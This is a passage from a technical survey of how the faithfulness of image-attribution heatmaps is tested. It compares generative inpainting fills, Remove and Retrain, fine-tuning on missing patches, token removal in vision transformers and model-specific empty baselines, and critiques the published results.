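On three convolutional networks, tests with simple fills ranked SmoothGrad first, while the new test favoured Grad-CAM or FullGrad, which combines gradients from every layer. Cohen and colleagues suspect that SmoothGrad wins the older tests because its highest-ranked pixels are scattered across the image, and replacing scattered pixels disrupts a network's predictions. This is plausible, but the new test changes more than the fill. It defines success differently, and it averages each heatmap into patches because Stable Diffusion handles isolated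 pixels poorly. The averaging suits coarse methods such as Grad-CAM.

The new test also separated real attributions from random ones more clearly. With each test's scores scaled from 0 to 1, the average gap between real and random attributions was 0.49 on ResNet-50, compared with 0.43 for blur, the best simple fill. On VGG, an older convolutional network, it was 0.55 against 0.42. On a vision transformer, the new test did about as well as blur and the mean colour.

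Part of these gaps between attribution methods and random maps may come from the weighting rather than from realism. If each random map is drawn afresh, its top 10% of pixels for the new prediction will fall in the permitted area only 19% of the time, so its successes count for little. An attribution method that produced the same heatmap for every image would keep its full weight, even though it ignored the model.

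Cohen and colleagues also showed pairs of heatmaps to 22 people, who strongly preferred the one the new test ranked higher. This indicates that the test favours heatmaps people find convincing, which is different from being faithful.

Generative fills have since spread to other fields. *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) applies them in ecology, where an implausible image is of little use to an expert. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) regenerates a detector's input instead of retraining the detector, and also deletes an equal amount of content at random as a control.

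### When the fill puts the evidence back

The main objection to realistic fills is that the most plausible replacement may be the same feature the tester removed. Picard and colleagues give the example of a classifier that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. The inpainting model restores the snow the tester removes and later paints more snow where the tester removes the dog, so the image ends up with more evidence for "husky" than it had at the start. The classifier's confidence may stay high or even rise, and an attribution that correctly ranked the snow first gets a poor score. Picard and colleagues conclude that such fills suit only models that ignore the background, which a tester cannot assume in advance.

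Defenders can reply that a conditional fill is a legitimate way to measure how much information the removed features added. Blücher and colleagues explain that averaging a model's predictions over all plausible completions gives the best prediction from the remaining features. If the rest of the scene makes snow nearly certain, the snowy pixels added little information.

This reply defends the fill as a measure of information, but faithfulness concerns what the model used. A linear model with two features that always have equal values again shows the difference. Here both features are 1, their average is 0, and their weights are 1 and 0, so only the first affects the output. With a zero fill, removing the first feature and then the second gives outputs of 0 and 0, while the reverse order gives 1 and 0, so the correct ranking scores better. A conditional fill restores whichever feature is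 removed first, so both orders give 1 and then 0, and the correct and incorrect rankings score the same.

Steering the fill is a better answer. A diffusion model trained on healthy tissue should not repaint a tumour, and a prompt for another class makes Stable Diffusion less likely to repaint the original object. But neither method fully solves the snow problem. A prompt for "wolf" could easily produce a wolf in the snow, and a tester who does not know that the model relies on snow would not think to exclude it.

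Picard and colleagues illustrate a related problem with two masks for the same photo, one made of random pixels and the other more structured. A diffusion model repaints both masked versions into images with the same content, so both attributions get the same deletion score. A fixed grey fill would have kept the two images distinct. Avoiding such coincidences conflicts with the aim of ROAD, because they become more likely the better a fill hides which pixels it replaced.

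The example is a single pair of masks, so it does not show how often the problem occurs. It is most likely with small or scattered holes, which leave plenty of clues about what was there. Removing larger patches makes it less likely, and comparing against random ordering helps detect it. If random maps score as well as real attributions across a whole dataset, the fill is restoring too much.

The score also depends on the inpainting model's abilities, and Picard and colleagues argue that its influence is hard to separate from that of the classifier under test. Before running their test, Cohen and colleagues had Stable Diffusion generate 20 images of each class and kept only the classes that the classifier recognised at least half the time. For ResNet-50, 661 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes passed. They left out any photo whose second-choice class failed this check. The generator has particular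 trouble with finely distinguished classes. They also replaced at most 50% of each image, because with larger holes Stable Diffusion often just adds a second object.

Removing random patches with the same inpainting model estimates how inpainting affects the classifier in general, but not how it affects the classifier when it fills the regions that an attribution selects. Repeating the test with a second inpainting model would be a more direct check, but it takes a lot of computation. Blücher et al. and Cohen et al. both describe even one diffusion model as slow, and a random fill ideally needs several draws for every image.

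## The view that the model should learn to handle missing inputs

A realistic fill makes the altered image resemble the model's training data. Another way to make the two match is to train the model on altered images. On this view, a grey patch distorts the test only because the model has never been trained to treat grey as missing input. A related proposal is to use a model that can leave out parts of its input, so that no fill is needed.

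In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018), a ResNet50 classified 76.68% of intact ImageNet photos correctly. Replacing a random 90% of each photo's pixels with the mean colour cut its accuracy to 0.5%, but new ResNet50s trained on photos altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining tenth of the pixels therefore still held most of the information needed, and the original network failed mainly because it had not been trained on such images.

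### Remove and Retrain

Hooker and colleagues built this idea into a test called Remove and Retrain (ROAR), which is the retraining test that Rong and colleagues later analysed for mask leakage. It works as follows:

1. Train a classifier and compute an attribution for every image in both the training set and the test set.
2. In both sets, replace the highest-ranked 10% of each image's pixels with the mean colour.
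3. Train a new classifier with the same architecture on the altered training set, starting from random weights, and measure its accuracy on the altered test set.
4. Train four more in the same way and average the five accuracies, because training runs vary.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels replaced.

Lower accuracy means a better attribution. As controls, they used random ordering and a simple edge detector, neither of which depends on the model.

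The test requires a lot of computation. For 18 attribution methods and three photo collections, Hooker and colleagues made 540 altered datasets and trained five networks on each. Some of these datasets were for a reverse test that keeps the highest-ranked pixels, which separated the methods less clearly.

Saliency, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation had appeared to work when the model was not retrained. After retraining, all three of these basic methods did worse than random ordering on every dataset and at every level of removal, as did SmoothGrad. Two variants of SmoothGrad beat random ordering by a wide margin: SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the noisy gradients before averaging them, and VarGrad, which takes their variance.

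Mask leakage may explain part of this result. Unlike random masks, masks made from gradients can leak information about the class, so a method could score worse than random ordering even if it found the right pixels.

### The retrained model is a different model

A more basic objection is that ROAR computes its attributions on one model and measures accuracy on another. For the husky classifier that relies on snow, a faithful attribution marks the snow as important, so the tester removes it from every photo. A new classifier trained on the edited photos learns to recognise the dogs instead. Its accuracy stays high, so the faithful attribution gets a poor score.

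Hooker and colleagues raised this objection themselves. They replied that if accuracy drops, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original model too. If accuracy holds, either the pixels were uninformative or other pixels carry the same information. When information is redundant, they expect accuracy to drop suddenly once the last copy is gone, so they test several levels of removal.

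The reply is reasonable for a model that uses most of the available evidence, but it doesn't help with the husky classifier. The dog and the snow carry similar information about the label, so neither ROAR nor conditional fills can show which one the original model relied on.

Hooker and colleagues' own demonstration has this problem. They generated data with 16 features, only 4 of which carried information about the label, and fitted a linear model. They then removed features in the order given by the worst possible ranking, starting with the 12 uninformative ones. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly. With retraining, it held until they began removing the informative features, and they concluded that only ROAR had shown the ranking to be bad.

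But the original model did use the uninformative features. All 16 features contained a share of the same random noise, and a least-squares fit uses the 12 uninformative ones to estimate that noise and subtract it from the other 4. Removing them therefore makes the original model less accurate, which explains at least part of the fall in accuracy without retraining. ROAR correctly identified the 4 features that predict the label but missed the model's use of the other 12.

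### The bias towards blurry maps

The 2026 version of *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* proves this weakness with an example in which each image has two random black-or-white pixels and the label is the colour of the first. If a model relies on the second pixel, a faithful attribution ranks that pixel highest. After it is removed, a new classifier can still read the label from the first pixel and is always right, so the faithful attribution gets the worst possible ROAR score. A rule that ranks the first pixel highest for every model gets the best possible score, because removing that pixel means the new classifier can only guess, even though the rule contains no information about any of the models.

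The paper then tests for the same effect in real classifiers. It smooths attribution maps with a Gaussian filter or with max-pooling, which replaces each value with the highest value nearby. Neither operation uses the model or the image, so the smoothed map cannot contain more information about the model than the original map. This follows from the data processing inequality, which states that processing a signal cannot add information about its source.

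Smoothing still usually improved the score. Across three datasets, nine kinds of map and three levels of removal, Gaussian smoothing lowered the new classifier's accuracy in 76 of 81 comparisons and max-pooling in 74. With ROAD, the counts were 78 and 76, so its less visible fill does not remove the bias. Some differences were small. Grad-CAM gave mixed results, probably because its maps are already coarse and smoothing changes them little.

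The bias had appeared earlier in *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), which introduced the attribution method InputIBA. Smoothing InputIBA's maps raised its ROAR result to about the level of Grad-CAM.

These results do not prove that the higher scores are undeserved. Smoothing a noisy attribution adds no information, but it could still improve the ranking, just as averaging several noisy measurements gives a better estimate. Comparing two kinds of random mask is more convincing, because neither contains information about the model. One removes scattered pixels, and the other removes a single rectangle of the same total area. The table shows the new classifier's accuracy on CUB-200, a dataset of bird photos. Lower accuracy counts as better.

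| Share of image removed | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered random pixels | 75.6% | 72.7% | 71.0% | 67.7% | 62.0% |
| One random rectangle | 65.9% | 43.8% | 28.2% | 17.1% | 5.3% |

When the missing pixels are scattered, their neighbours still show roughly what was there, while a rectangle can hide a whole object. ROAR therefore gives better scores to compact masks, whether or not they are faithful. The paper also measured the total variation of each method's map, which is how much neighbouring values differ. A linear fit on total variation accounted for 82% to 95% of the differences in accuracy between methods, depending on the dataset and the level of removal. The paper recommends reporting total variation next to ROAR scores.

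The bias might also explain why VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared did well. Hooker and colleagues noticed that these two methods seemed to remove whole objects, while the others removed pixels spread more widely over the image. But the bias does not explain why the basic methods did worse than random ordering, because randomly chosen pixels are about as scattered as a mask can be.

### Training on random gaps

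Many of ROAR's problems come from training on masks produced by the attributions. If the training masks are random instead, they carry no information about the class, and a single model can be used to test every attribution method. Hase et al. and Madsen et al. took this approach with text.

Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, applied this approach to images, text and time series. They fine-tune the model once on inputs with a random share of features missing. During the test, they remove only a random part of the features that the attribution selects, and never a larger share of the input than was missing in training.

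To check the result, they made versions of a good attribution with increasing amounts of it replaced by noise, so their correct order was known. The table shows how well four tests recovered this order on two collections of small photos when the tests removed the most important features. A correlation of −1 means the order was recovered perfectly, and +1 means it was exactly reversed.

| Dataset and attribution | Full removal, original model | ROAR | Partial removal, original model | Partial removal, fine-tuned model |
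|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, SmoothGrad-Squared | −0.68 | −0.66 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| CIFAR-100, Grad-CAM | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.20 | −0.60 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, SmoothGrad-Squared | −0.69 | −0.83 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, Grad-CAM | −0.97 | 0.63 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

ROAR ranked the Grad-CAM maps in almost exactly the wrong order on CIFAR-100. Zheng and colleagues suggest that leaked class information and unstable training caused this. The blurriness bias can't be the cause, since it should have favoured the clean, smooth maps over the noisy ones.

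The paper's own test did best, but fine-tuning made a difference in only one of the four rows. In the other three, removing only some of the selected features was enough, even without fine-tuning. These results support removing fewer features more clearly than they support training the model on missing inputs.

### The in-domain single-deletion score

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024), in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, keep the removals as small as possible and match the training to them exactly. They divide each image into 16 patches and fine-tune a trained classifier for 30 passes through ImageNet. Half of the training images are intact and half have one random patch replaced. The test then has three steps:

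1. Delete each of the 16 patches in turn, restoring the previous one each time, and record how far the raw score for the correct class drops.
2. Add up the attribution's values within each patch.
3. Compute the rank correlation between the 16 drops and the 16 sums, and average it over all images.

In symbols, with r for the rank correlation and Aₘ for the attribution's total in patch m,

score = average over images of r( Aₘ , f(x) − f(x with patch m replaced) ).

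A score of 1 means that the attribution ranks the patches in the same order as the drops in output when each is deleted. With four patches, for example, deletions might lower the output by 5, 1, 3 and 0, while the attribution gives the patches 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. The attribution reverses the order of the second and third patches, so the correlation is 0.8.

The table compares scores on ResNet50 with and without the fine-tuning. Both tests set the deleted patch to zero after normalisation, which makes it the mean colour.

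| Attribution method | Original model | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.342 | 0.236 |
| Integrated gradients, uniform-noise baseline | 0.261 | 0.255 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.208 | 0.196 |
| RISE | 0.192 | 0.131 |
| Saliency | 0.183 | 0.127 |
| Gradient times input | 0.056 | 0.070 |

Fine-tuning changed which method ranked first, although the rankings of all the methods with and without it still had a correlation of 0.89. Integrated gradients scored better with a noise baseline than with the zero baseline used in the test, so sharing the test's baseline does not always help. RISE scored better with the zero baseline, and its uniform-noise version scored only 0.065.

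BagNet-33 had the highest score, 0.797. It classifies an image from small local pieces, which was meant to make it easy to explain. Attributions for such a network should predict the effect of deleting a patch unusually well, so the result is some evidence that the score measures what it should.

Hesse and colleagues also repeated the fine-tuning and the test with uniform noise and with heavy blur instead of the zero fill. The correlation with the zero-fill ranking was 0.99 for uniform noise and 0.96 for heavy blur. The researchers conclude that the score is very stable when the baseline changes.

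These figures are high, but the three fills are more similar than they look. The noise ranges from −1 to 1, so in a linear model its average effect is the same as that of the zero fill. Heavy blur leaves roughly the local average colour. A black or white fill would have been a harder test because it changes xᵢ − bᵢ much more. Hesse and colleagues give no corresponding figures for the original model, so it is unclear how much of the stability comes from fine-tuning and how much from deleting only a sixteenth of the image.

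One answer to the "different model" objection is that fine-tuning changed the network little. Accuracy on intact photos rose slightly, from 76.12% to 76.92%. The probability assigned to the correct class differed by 0.049 on average between the original and fine-tuned ResNet50, compared with 0.133 between the original and VGG-16. But VGG-16 has a different architecture, so a larger difference is to be expected. A second ResNet50 trained from another random initialization would have been a better comparison.

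A simpler answer is to deploy the fine-tuned model, whose accuracy is no worse, so that the model being tested is also the one in use. This works only for people who control the training, and fine-tuning a ResNet50 took Hesse and colleagues about seven hours.

Deleting one patch at a time also misses redundancy. If either of a dog's ears is enough for the classifier, deleting one does not change the output, so the test treats both as unimportant. The score does not measure detail within a patch. With 64 smaller patches, most methods scored between 0 and 0.06, too close together to be useful.

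### Missingness bias

In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) studied how a fill affects a model that has had no such training. They use the term "missingness bias" for errors caused by the removed regions themselves rather than by the loss of their content. They divided 10,000 ImageNet photos into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and removed increasing numbers of patches, painting them black for a ResNet50 and leaving them out of the input for ViT-S, a vision transformer of similar size.

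The ResNet50's predictions drifted towards a few classes that resemble the mask, such as "crossword puzzle", "maze" and "carton". They changed quickly even when the least relevant patches were blacked out first. By the time a quarter of the image was black, most of the new predictions were unrelated to the photo. The transformer usually kept its original prediction, and when it didn't, it tended to predict a related class.

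Filling the missing regions with the mean colour, a random colour or random noise gave much the same results for the ResNet50. Blur reduced the bias, but people could still roughly recognise completely blurred photos, so blur had not removed all the evidence.

The bias can prevent a deletion test from distinguishing a network's own explanations from random ones. Jain and colleagues tested four sets of LIME explanations on a ResNet50 and a transformer: the network's own, those of an identical network trained from a different random start, those of the other architecture, and random ones. On the ResNet50, removing the top-ranked patches changed predictions at about the same rate for all four sets. On the transformer, predictions changed most with its own explanations and second most with those of the identical network, while the ResNet50's and the random ones had little effect.

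The transformer's own explanations scored better than the ResNet50's partly because LIME generated them by leaving patches out, as the test did, whereas the ResNet50's explanations were generated with black fills. Explanations from the transformer's twin, which differed only in its random initialization, were generated with the same removal method as the test and still scored worse, so the test could detect a difference due to initialization alone. This strengthens the case against ROAR, which retrains from a new random initialization every time.

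Jain and colleagues also retrained both networks with half of the patches missing. The ResNet50 then kept its predictions much longer, and its own explanations clearly beat the other three. The transformer's results hardly changed. They conclude that convolutional networks, unlike vision transformers, need retraining for such tests.

### Leaving patches out of a transformer

A vision transformer turns each image patch into a token that also encodes the patch's position. Its attention layers accept any number of tokens, so a tester can remove a patch by deleting its token. The tester does this after the positions have been added, so the remaining tokens keep their original positions.

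Attention masking has the same effect without changing the number of tokens. In each attention layer, a token collects information from the others as a weighted average, with weights

weight of token j = exp(sⱼ) / Σ exp(sₖ),

where sⱼ measures how relevant token j is and the sum runs over all the tokens. Masking sets the hidden token's s to minus infinity, so its weight becomes zero and the other weights grow until they add up to 1 again.

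Convolutional networks have no simple equivalent, because their filters slide over a continuous grid and need a number at every position. Sridhar and colleagues mention modified convolutional networks that suppress the influence of removed regions, but these changes are specific to each architecture.

Token removal also works only on whole patches. If a region covers part of a patch, Jain and colleagues drop the entire token, which removes slightly more than the attribution selected. Pixel-level attributions lose their fine detail in such a test.

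*Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) relies on token removal and describes it as causing no missingness bias. Jain and colleagues' results support a weaker claim. When they blacked out image patches, their transformer already showed far less of this bias than the ResNet50, and dropping the tokens instead reduced it further. Much of the advantage therefore comes from the transformer itself.

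### Is an absent patch neutral?

Leaving a token out avoids choosing a colour, but it still implies a default value for that token. Suppose a layer averages three tokens with values 8, 2 and 4 and weights 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. The result is 5.5. Without the first token, the other two weights double and the result is 3. Keeping the first token but changing its value to 3 would give the same result. Within one attention step, then, dropping a token is the same as filling it with the weighted average of the others, which may be a sensible default.

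The model may also never have seen an incomplete image in training. There is fairly good evidence that this does little harm on ImageNet, where Jain and colleagues' transformer behaved almost the same whether or not it was trained with missing patches. In the breast MRI tests, attention masking also clearly separated every attribution method from random ordering.

Sridhar and colleagues' results on medical data are less reassuring. They score the shift in a model's predictions using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. A model that classifies half of all intact scans as healthy, but three-quarters of incomplete ones, scores about 0.13.

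On one set of medical images, hiding patches from a vision transformer's attention reduced the shift only slightly, from a score of 0.170 with black patches to 0.150. Filling the patches with the mean colour instead reduced it to 0.097.

Built-in support for missing values can work worse than filling them in. XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, accepts tables with empty cells and sends a missing value down a default branch at each split. On two medical tables, Sridhar and colleagues found that this feature produced a larger shift than filling in the mean, in one case 0.213 compared with 0.102. If the training data had no empty cells, the model had no examples from which to learn where to send them.

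Sridhar and colleagues propose a cheaper remedy than retraining. They leave the model unchanged and train one linear layer on its outputs,

corrected scores = W × scores + b,

so that the prediction for an incomplete input matches the model's own prediction for the intact one. On the image dataset above, this cut the shift to 0.009. It needs only the model's class scores, and it worked best with a separate correction for each level of removal.

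The layer receives only the network's final scores, so it cannot recover evidence that the network failed to extract from the visible part of the image. It can restore the correct class frequencies while still getting individual images wrong. Its training also rewards it for returning the original answer even when that answer depended on the missing features, and a deletion test is meant to detect that dependence. Sridhar and colleagues report better sufficiency scores for LIME and SHAP on brain scans after the correction, but this compares raw scores from two different models, which Edin and colleagues showed can mislead.

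## The view that each model has its own empty input

Retraining teaches a model to treat a chosen fill as missing input. A tester can instead leave the model unchanged and look for an input it already treats as empty. On this view, each model needs its own fill, because a network may respond to black or grey as evidence for some class even though they look empty to a person. *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients* mentions the extreme case of a classifier that tells black images from white ones. For that model, a black fill is the strongest possible evidence for one class.

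### What ordinary fills leave behind

Picard and colleagues tested eight baseline fills by giving a ResNet50 images made entirely of each one. An empty image should produce about the same output for every class, but for most of the fills the network confidently predicted particular classes. The researchers blame this leftover class information for the unstable deletion rankings. It can't be the only cause, because changing the fill can reverse a ranking even in a linear model.

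Lerma and Lucas (2022) report the class probabilities VGG19 produces for an all-black image in *Baseline Computation for Attribution Methods Based on Interpolated Inputs*. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so a uniform output would give each a probability of 0.001. VGG19 gave 0.076 to "matchstick", 0.057 to "nematode" (a kind of worm) and 0.03 to "digital clock", perhaps because photos of all three often have dark backgrounds. The probability for "matchstick" is 76 times the uniform value, but still far from a confident prediction.

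A fill can also fail by preserving evidence from the photo. LIME hides each segment of an image by painting it in the segment's own mean colour. Sokol and Flach (2020), in *Towards Faithful and Meaningful Interpretable Representations*, tried this on a photo that a classifier labelled "Eskimo dog" with a probability of 83%. When they painted over all but one segment, the probability was still 77% with the mean colours, compared with 9% with black. The mean colours left a coarse mosaic in which the edges between segments still showed the dog's outline.

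They then ran a larger test on 100 ImageNet photos with Inception v3, another convolutional network. They divided each photo into 5 to 40 segments, hid random selections of them and measured how much the probability of the original top class changed. To hide a segment, they filled it with one of six fixed colours, a random colour or the segment's own mean colour. The mean colour changed the probability least. The difference between it and the other fills was larger for smaller segments, because a small segment is often nearly uniform and so looks much like its mean.

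The six fixed colours, which ranged from black to pink, gave very similar results. This slightly weakens the case for a model-specific fill, since it suggests that the choice of solid colour hardly affects how fast the original class loses support. But the test did not record the other classes, so it would miss a fill that the network classifies as another object, such as a matchstick.

### Two requirements and a trade-off

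Picard and colleagues require a baseline to remove information without making the image too unfamiliar to the model.

They measure information removal by how far the model's average logit falls as the fill covers more of the image. Logits are the raw class scores from which a classifier computes its probabilities.

To measure familiarity, Picard and colleagues use the activations of the penultimate layer, the list of numbers from which the last layer computes the logits. They take the distance from the altered image's list to the nearest list for a training image. A large distance means that the altered image is out-of-distribution for this model, whatever it looks like to a person. The method comes from *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (Sun, Ming and colleagues, 2022), which uses the distance to the k-th nearest training image. Picard and colleagues set k to 1.

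None of the ordinary fills did well on both measures. The fills that lowered the logits most also moved the images furthest from the training data, and those that kept the images close to that data left more information in them.

The distances also showed that about 80% of the insertion score came from images far from the training data, while about 80% of the deletion score came from images fairly close to it. Picard and colleagues conclude that insertion mainly measures how a model handles unfamiliar images.

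Proponents of this view reject inpainting as a way out of the trade-off because it can restore evidence, such as the snow behind a husky. They want a fill that depends on the model and is the same for every photo.

### Constructing an empty image

Their solution is to search for an image that brings the activations of the penultimate layer close to zero. Let h(x) be these activations for an image x. The last layer multiplies them by a table of weights W and adds a fixed number, called a bias, for each class:

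logits = W·h(x) + b.

If h(x) is zero, the first term disappears and the classifier outputs only its biases b. The image itself contributes nothing to the prediction.

Picard and colleagues restrict the search so that the result keeps some of the structure of a natural photo. A Fourier transform describes an image as a sum of wave patterns. Each wave has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which determines where its peaks fall. The search fixes all the magnitudes, written r, at their average over the dataset and adjusts only the phases φ:

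φ* = the φ that minimises ‖h(F⁻¹(r·e^{iφ}))‖²

x* = F⁻¹(r·e^{iφ*}).

Here F⁻¹ turns the waves back into an image, and the squared double bars mean the sum of the squared activations. The technique comes from feature visualisation, which is usually used to find an image that activates some part of a network as strongly as possible.

Picard and colleagues constructed such images for nine ImageNet models. The images differed widely, and the model's architecture, training data and augmentation all affected them substantially. In their measurements, the constructed baseline removed information more efficiently than the ordinary fills while staying closer to the training data.

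Part of this advantage is built into the measures. The search drives the logits towards the biases, so a good result for information removal is almost guaranteed. The distance measure has a similar problem, because the distance from all-zero activations to the nearest training image is the length of the shortest activation vector in the training set. Suppose a network has two activations in its penultimate layer, and a new photo with activations (6, 8) is 5 away from its nearest training image, at (9, 4). If another training image is at (0, 4), the constructed image at (0, 0) is 4 away from it and would count as more familiar than the real photo.

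Sun and colleagues scale every list of activations to length 1 so that they don't compare lengths, a step they found essential for good results. But a list of zeros cannot be scaled to length 1, and if the activations are only close to zero, the scaled list depends on the small values that remain. The argument that zero activations keep the distance small therefore works only if the activations are not scaled this way.

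Near-zero activations may even be a sign of an unfamiliar image. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) trained networks on handwritten digits and small photos, then rotated the digits and added noise to the photos. As the inputs became less familiar, the signals in the later layers shrank and the biases increasingly determined the output. Across eight datasets of images and text, predictions on unfamiliar inputs moved towards the best guess a model could make without any input.

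These results support the idea that an image with near-zero activations provides little information, but they undermine the claim that it is in-distribution. Kang and colleagues did not find the tendency for adversarial inputs, which are altered to fool the network, and the ResNet50's confident predictions on pure fills do not fit it either.

### Placing the baseline where the model is undecided

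An earlier paper, *A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs* (Izzo, Lipani and colleagues, 2020), defines emptiness by the model's output instead of its activations. It starts from the threshold at which a user's decision changes. If a bank refuses a loan when the predicted risk of default exceeds 0.5, the baseline should be an input for which the model predicts exactly 0.5.

Many inputs meet this condition, so they add a fairness rule for models with a single layer. Each feature with a positive weight takes the value at the same percentile p of its distribution, and every other feature takes the value at percentile 100 − p. If debt raises the predicted risk and income lowers it, the baseline at p = 30 has debt at the 30th percentile and income at the 70th. Increasing p raises the predicted risk continuously from its lowest value to its highest, so the risk must equal 0.5 at some p.

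The method is harder to apply to networks with hidden layers. It splits the network into many single-layer models and works backwards through them, producing a separate baseline for every path from a unit in the first hidden layer to the output. A network with three hidden layers of 100 units each would have a million baselines. Each removed feature would also have many values at once, so a tester cannot simply write one of them into the original network's input.

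Izzo and colleagues tested their baseline for computing Shapley values on 100 synthetic datasets and on records of credit card clients. Removing features lowered the model's confidence steadily to zero only with their baseline. This is expected, because they measured confidence as the distance from a prediction of 0.5 and chose their baseline to give that prediction. In the Remove and Retrain test, their baseline did best on the credit card data, but averaging over baselines drawn from the dataset did better on the synthetic data.

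In *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions*, Haug, Zürn and colleagues (2021) compared six baselines on five tabular datasets and found that none was best in every case. They left out the neutral baseline because it worked only for certain networks and had no public code at the time.

*Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients* applies a similar idea to many classes. It searches for the input with the highest entropy,

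H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the probability of class i. Entropy is highest when all classes are equally likely. Among several networks trained on handwritten digits, the most uncertain plain image had a value near zero for some and well away from zero for others, which supports the view that emptiness depends on the model.

The paper also compared baselines for integrated gradients, using a removal test whose only fill was the maximum-entropy image. On a simple digit classifier, the maximum-entropy baseline scored 0.321, against 0.274 for the best ordinary baselines (higher is better). This is weak evidence for the maximum-entropy baseline, because the test used the same image as its fill. On a ResNet18, the maximum-entropy baseline scored 0.445, slightly below Gaussian noise at 0.451, even though it again matched the test's fill.

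A model can also be undecided about an input that is full of evidence. For example, a photo with a dog on one side and a cat on the other may get equal probabilities for both. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), which introduced integrated gradients, warns of a similar problem. A tiny, carefully designed change to a photo of a microscope can give it a score of zero for "elephant", but if the altered photo is used as the baseline, the attributions may contain artefacts of it. Picard and colleagues' definition has the advantage of ruling out the photo of the dog and the cat, because it requires zero activations in the penultimate layer, where both animals would activate features.

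### Biases can favour a class

Zero activations do not guarantee equal outputs, though. If a two-class classifier has biases of 2 and 0, an image that produces no activations still gets probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12. Picard and colleagues say a pure baseline should produce almost equal logits, but their search does not require this.

The difference may be small for ImageNet. Kang and colleagues found that when one of the last layers receives no signal, the output is close to the class frequencies in the training data. ImageNet's classes are roughly balanced, so the biases should not strongly favour any class.

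Medical data are often unbalanced. If a tenth of the training scans show a disease, zero activations might correspond to a predicted probability of about 0.1, which is the model's guess without any evidence. The neutral baseline would be at 0.5, so it must contain enough evidence of disease to raise the prediction from 0.1 to 0.5. For a removal test, a prediction of 0.1 seems the better definition of empty, because removing all the evidence should return the model to its initial guess.

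### Many inputs can be equally empty

Even after choosing a definition, a tester may find many inputs that satisfy it, and the choice among them can affect rankings. The linear model from the earlier worked example has weights 2 and 1 and input (0.6, 0.9). Suppose an output of 0.6 counts as neutral. Both baselines in the table produce this output, but they require opposite rankings.

| Baseline | Output for the baseline | Drop from removing feature 1 | Drop from removing feature 2 | Best first removal |
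|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0.6) | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.3 | Feature 1 |
| (0.3, 0) | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.9 | Feature 2 |

The two drops add up to 1.5 in both rows because the output falls from 2.1 to 0.6 either way. Neutrality determines the total drop but not how much of it is due to each feature.

Image classifiers leave even more room for different solutions. A ResNet50 has 2,048 activations in its penultimate layer, while the search can adjust tens of thousands of phases. Picard and colleagues acknowledge that the search may not find the best solution, but do not report whether different starting points lead to the same image or the same ranking of attribution methods.

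Lerma and Lucas found a very different neutral image for VGG19. They started with black and adjusted the pixels to make the class probabilities more equal, with a penalty for moving too far from black. The result still looked black, with pixel values between −5 and 5.25 on a scale from 0 to 255, but no class had a probability above 0.0036. The heatmaps they computed for one photo hardly changed. This suggests that a large change in how neutral the baseline is can have almost no effect on an attribution, although a single photo is weak evidence.

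Morasso, Dolci and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods*, accept that different neutral baselines can produce very different attributions. They search for many points on the boundary between classes and choose one for each input, but so far they have tested this only on synthetic data. Their method also drops Picard and colleagues' requirement that the baseline be the same for every image, so the fill could carry information about the input it replaces.

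### An empty image and an empty patch

The search only ensures that the baseline image is empty as a whole. Most steps of a deletion test replace only some of a photo's pixels with the baseline's, and a patch of the baseline may not be empty inside a photo.

Suppose an edge-detecting model computes |x₁ − x₂|, the difference in brightness between two neighbouring pixels. A grey image with values (0.5, 0.5) gives 0, so grey is empty by any of the definitions above. A white wall with values (1, 1) also gives 0. But replacing only the second pixel of the wall with grey gives 0.5, because the fill creates an edge where there was none.

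The constructed baseline is subject to the same problem. Its magnitudes and phases describe waves that span the whole image, so a small piece of it keeps neither the average magnitudes nor the arrangement that made the activations vanish.

In *Can We Faithfully Represent Absence States to Compute Shapley Values*, Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2021) learn fill values from partly masked inputs. They describe a model's output as a sum of effects from combinations of features. For example, a bird's forehead, eyes and beak might form a combination that has an effect only when all three are present. Removing the forehead should eliminate the effect of every combination that includes it without creating new combinations.

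They masked random parts of 20 images from each of two datasets and added up the strength of all the combinations that remained or appeared. They subtracted the level found in pure noise and divided the result by the total for the intact image. Lower values are better.

| Fill | MNIST (digits) | CIFAR-10 (small photos) |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1.17 | 0.66 |
| Dataset mean | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Blur | 0.42 | 0.73 |
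| Conditional | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Learned values | 0.22 | 0.12 |

Zero was the worst fill for the digits but better than the mean or blur for the photos, so a fill that works well for one model and dataset may work badly for another. The learned values did best on both, partly because their training reduces the strength of small combinations, which this measure also counts. Learning them takes a lot of computation, and a few of the values depended on where the search started.

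### Comparing scores and rankings

If every model has its own fill, a tester can no longer compare deletion scores between models. In the four-patch example, switching from black to grey nearly doubled the deletion score of a perfect ranking, so a model whose empty input was black would seem to have much better explanations than one whose empty input was grey. Subtracting the score for random ordering does not solve this, because the switch also halved the perfect ranking's lead over it. Fine-tuning can also change a model's empty input, so scores from before and after are hard to compare.

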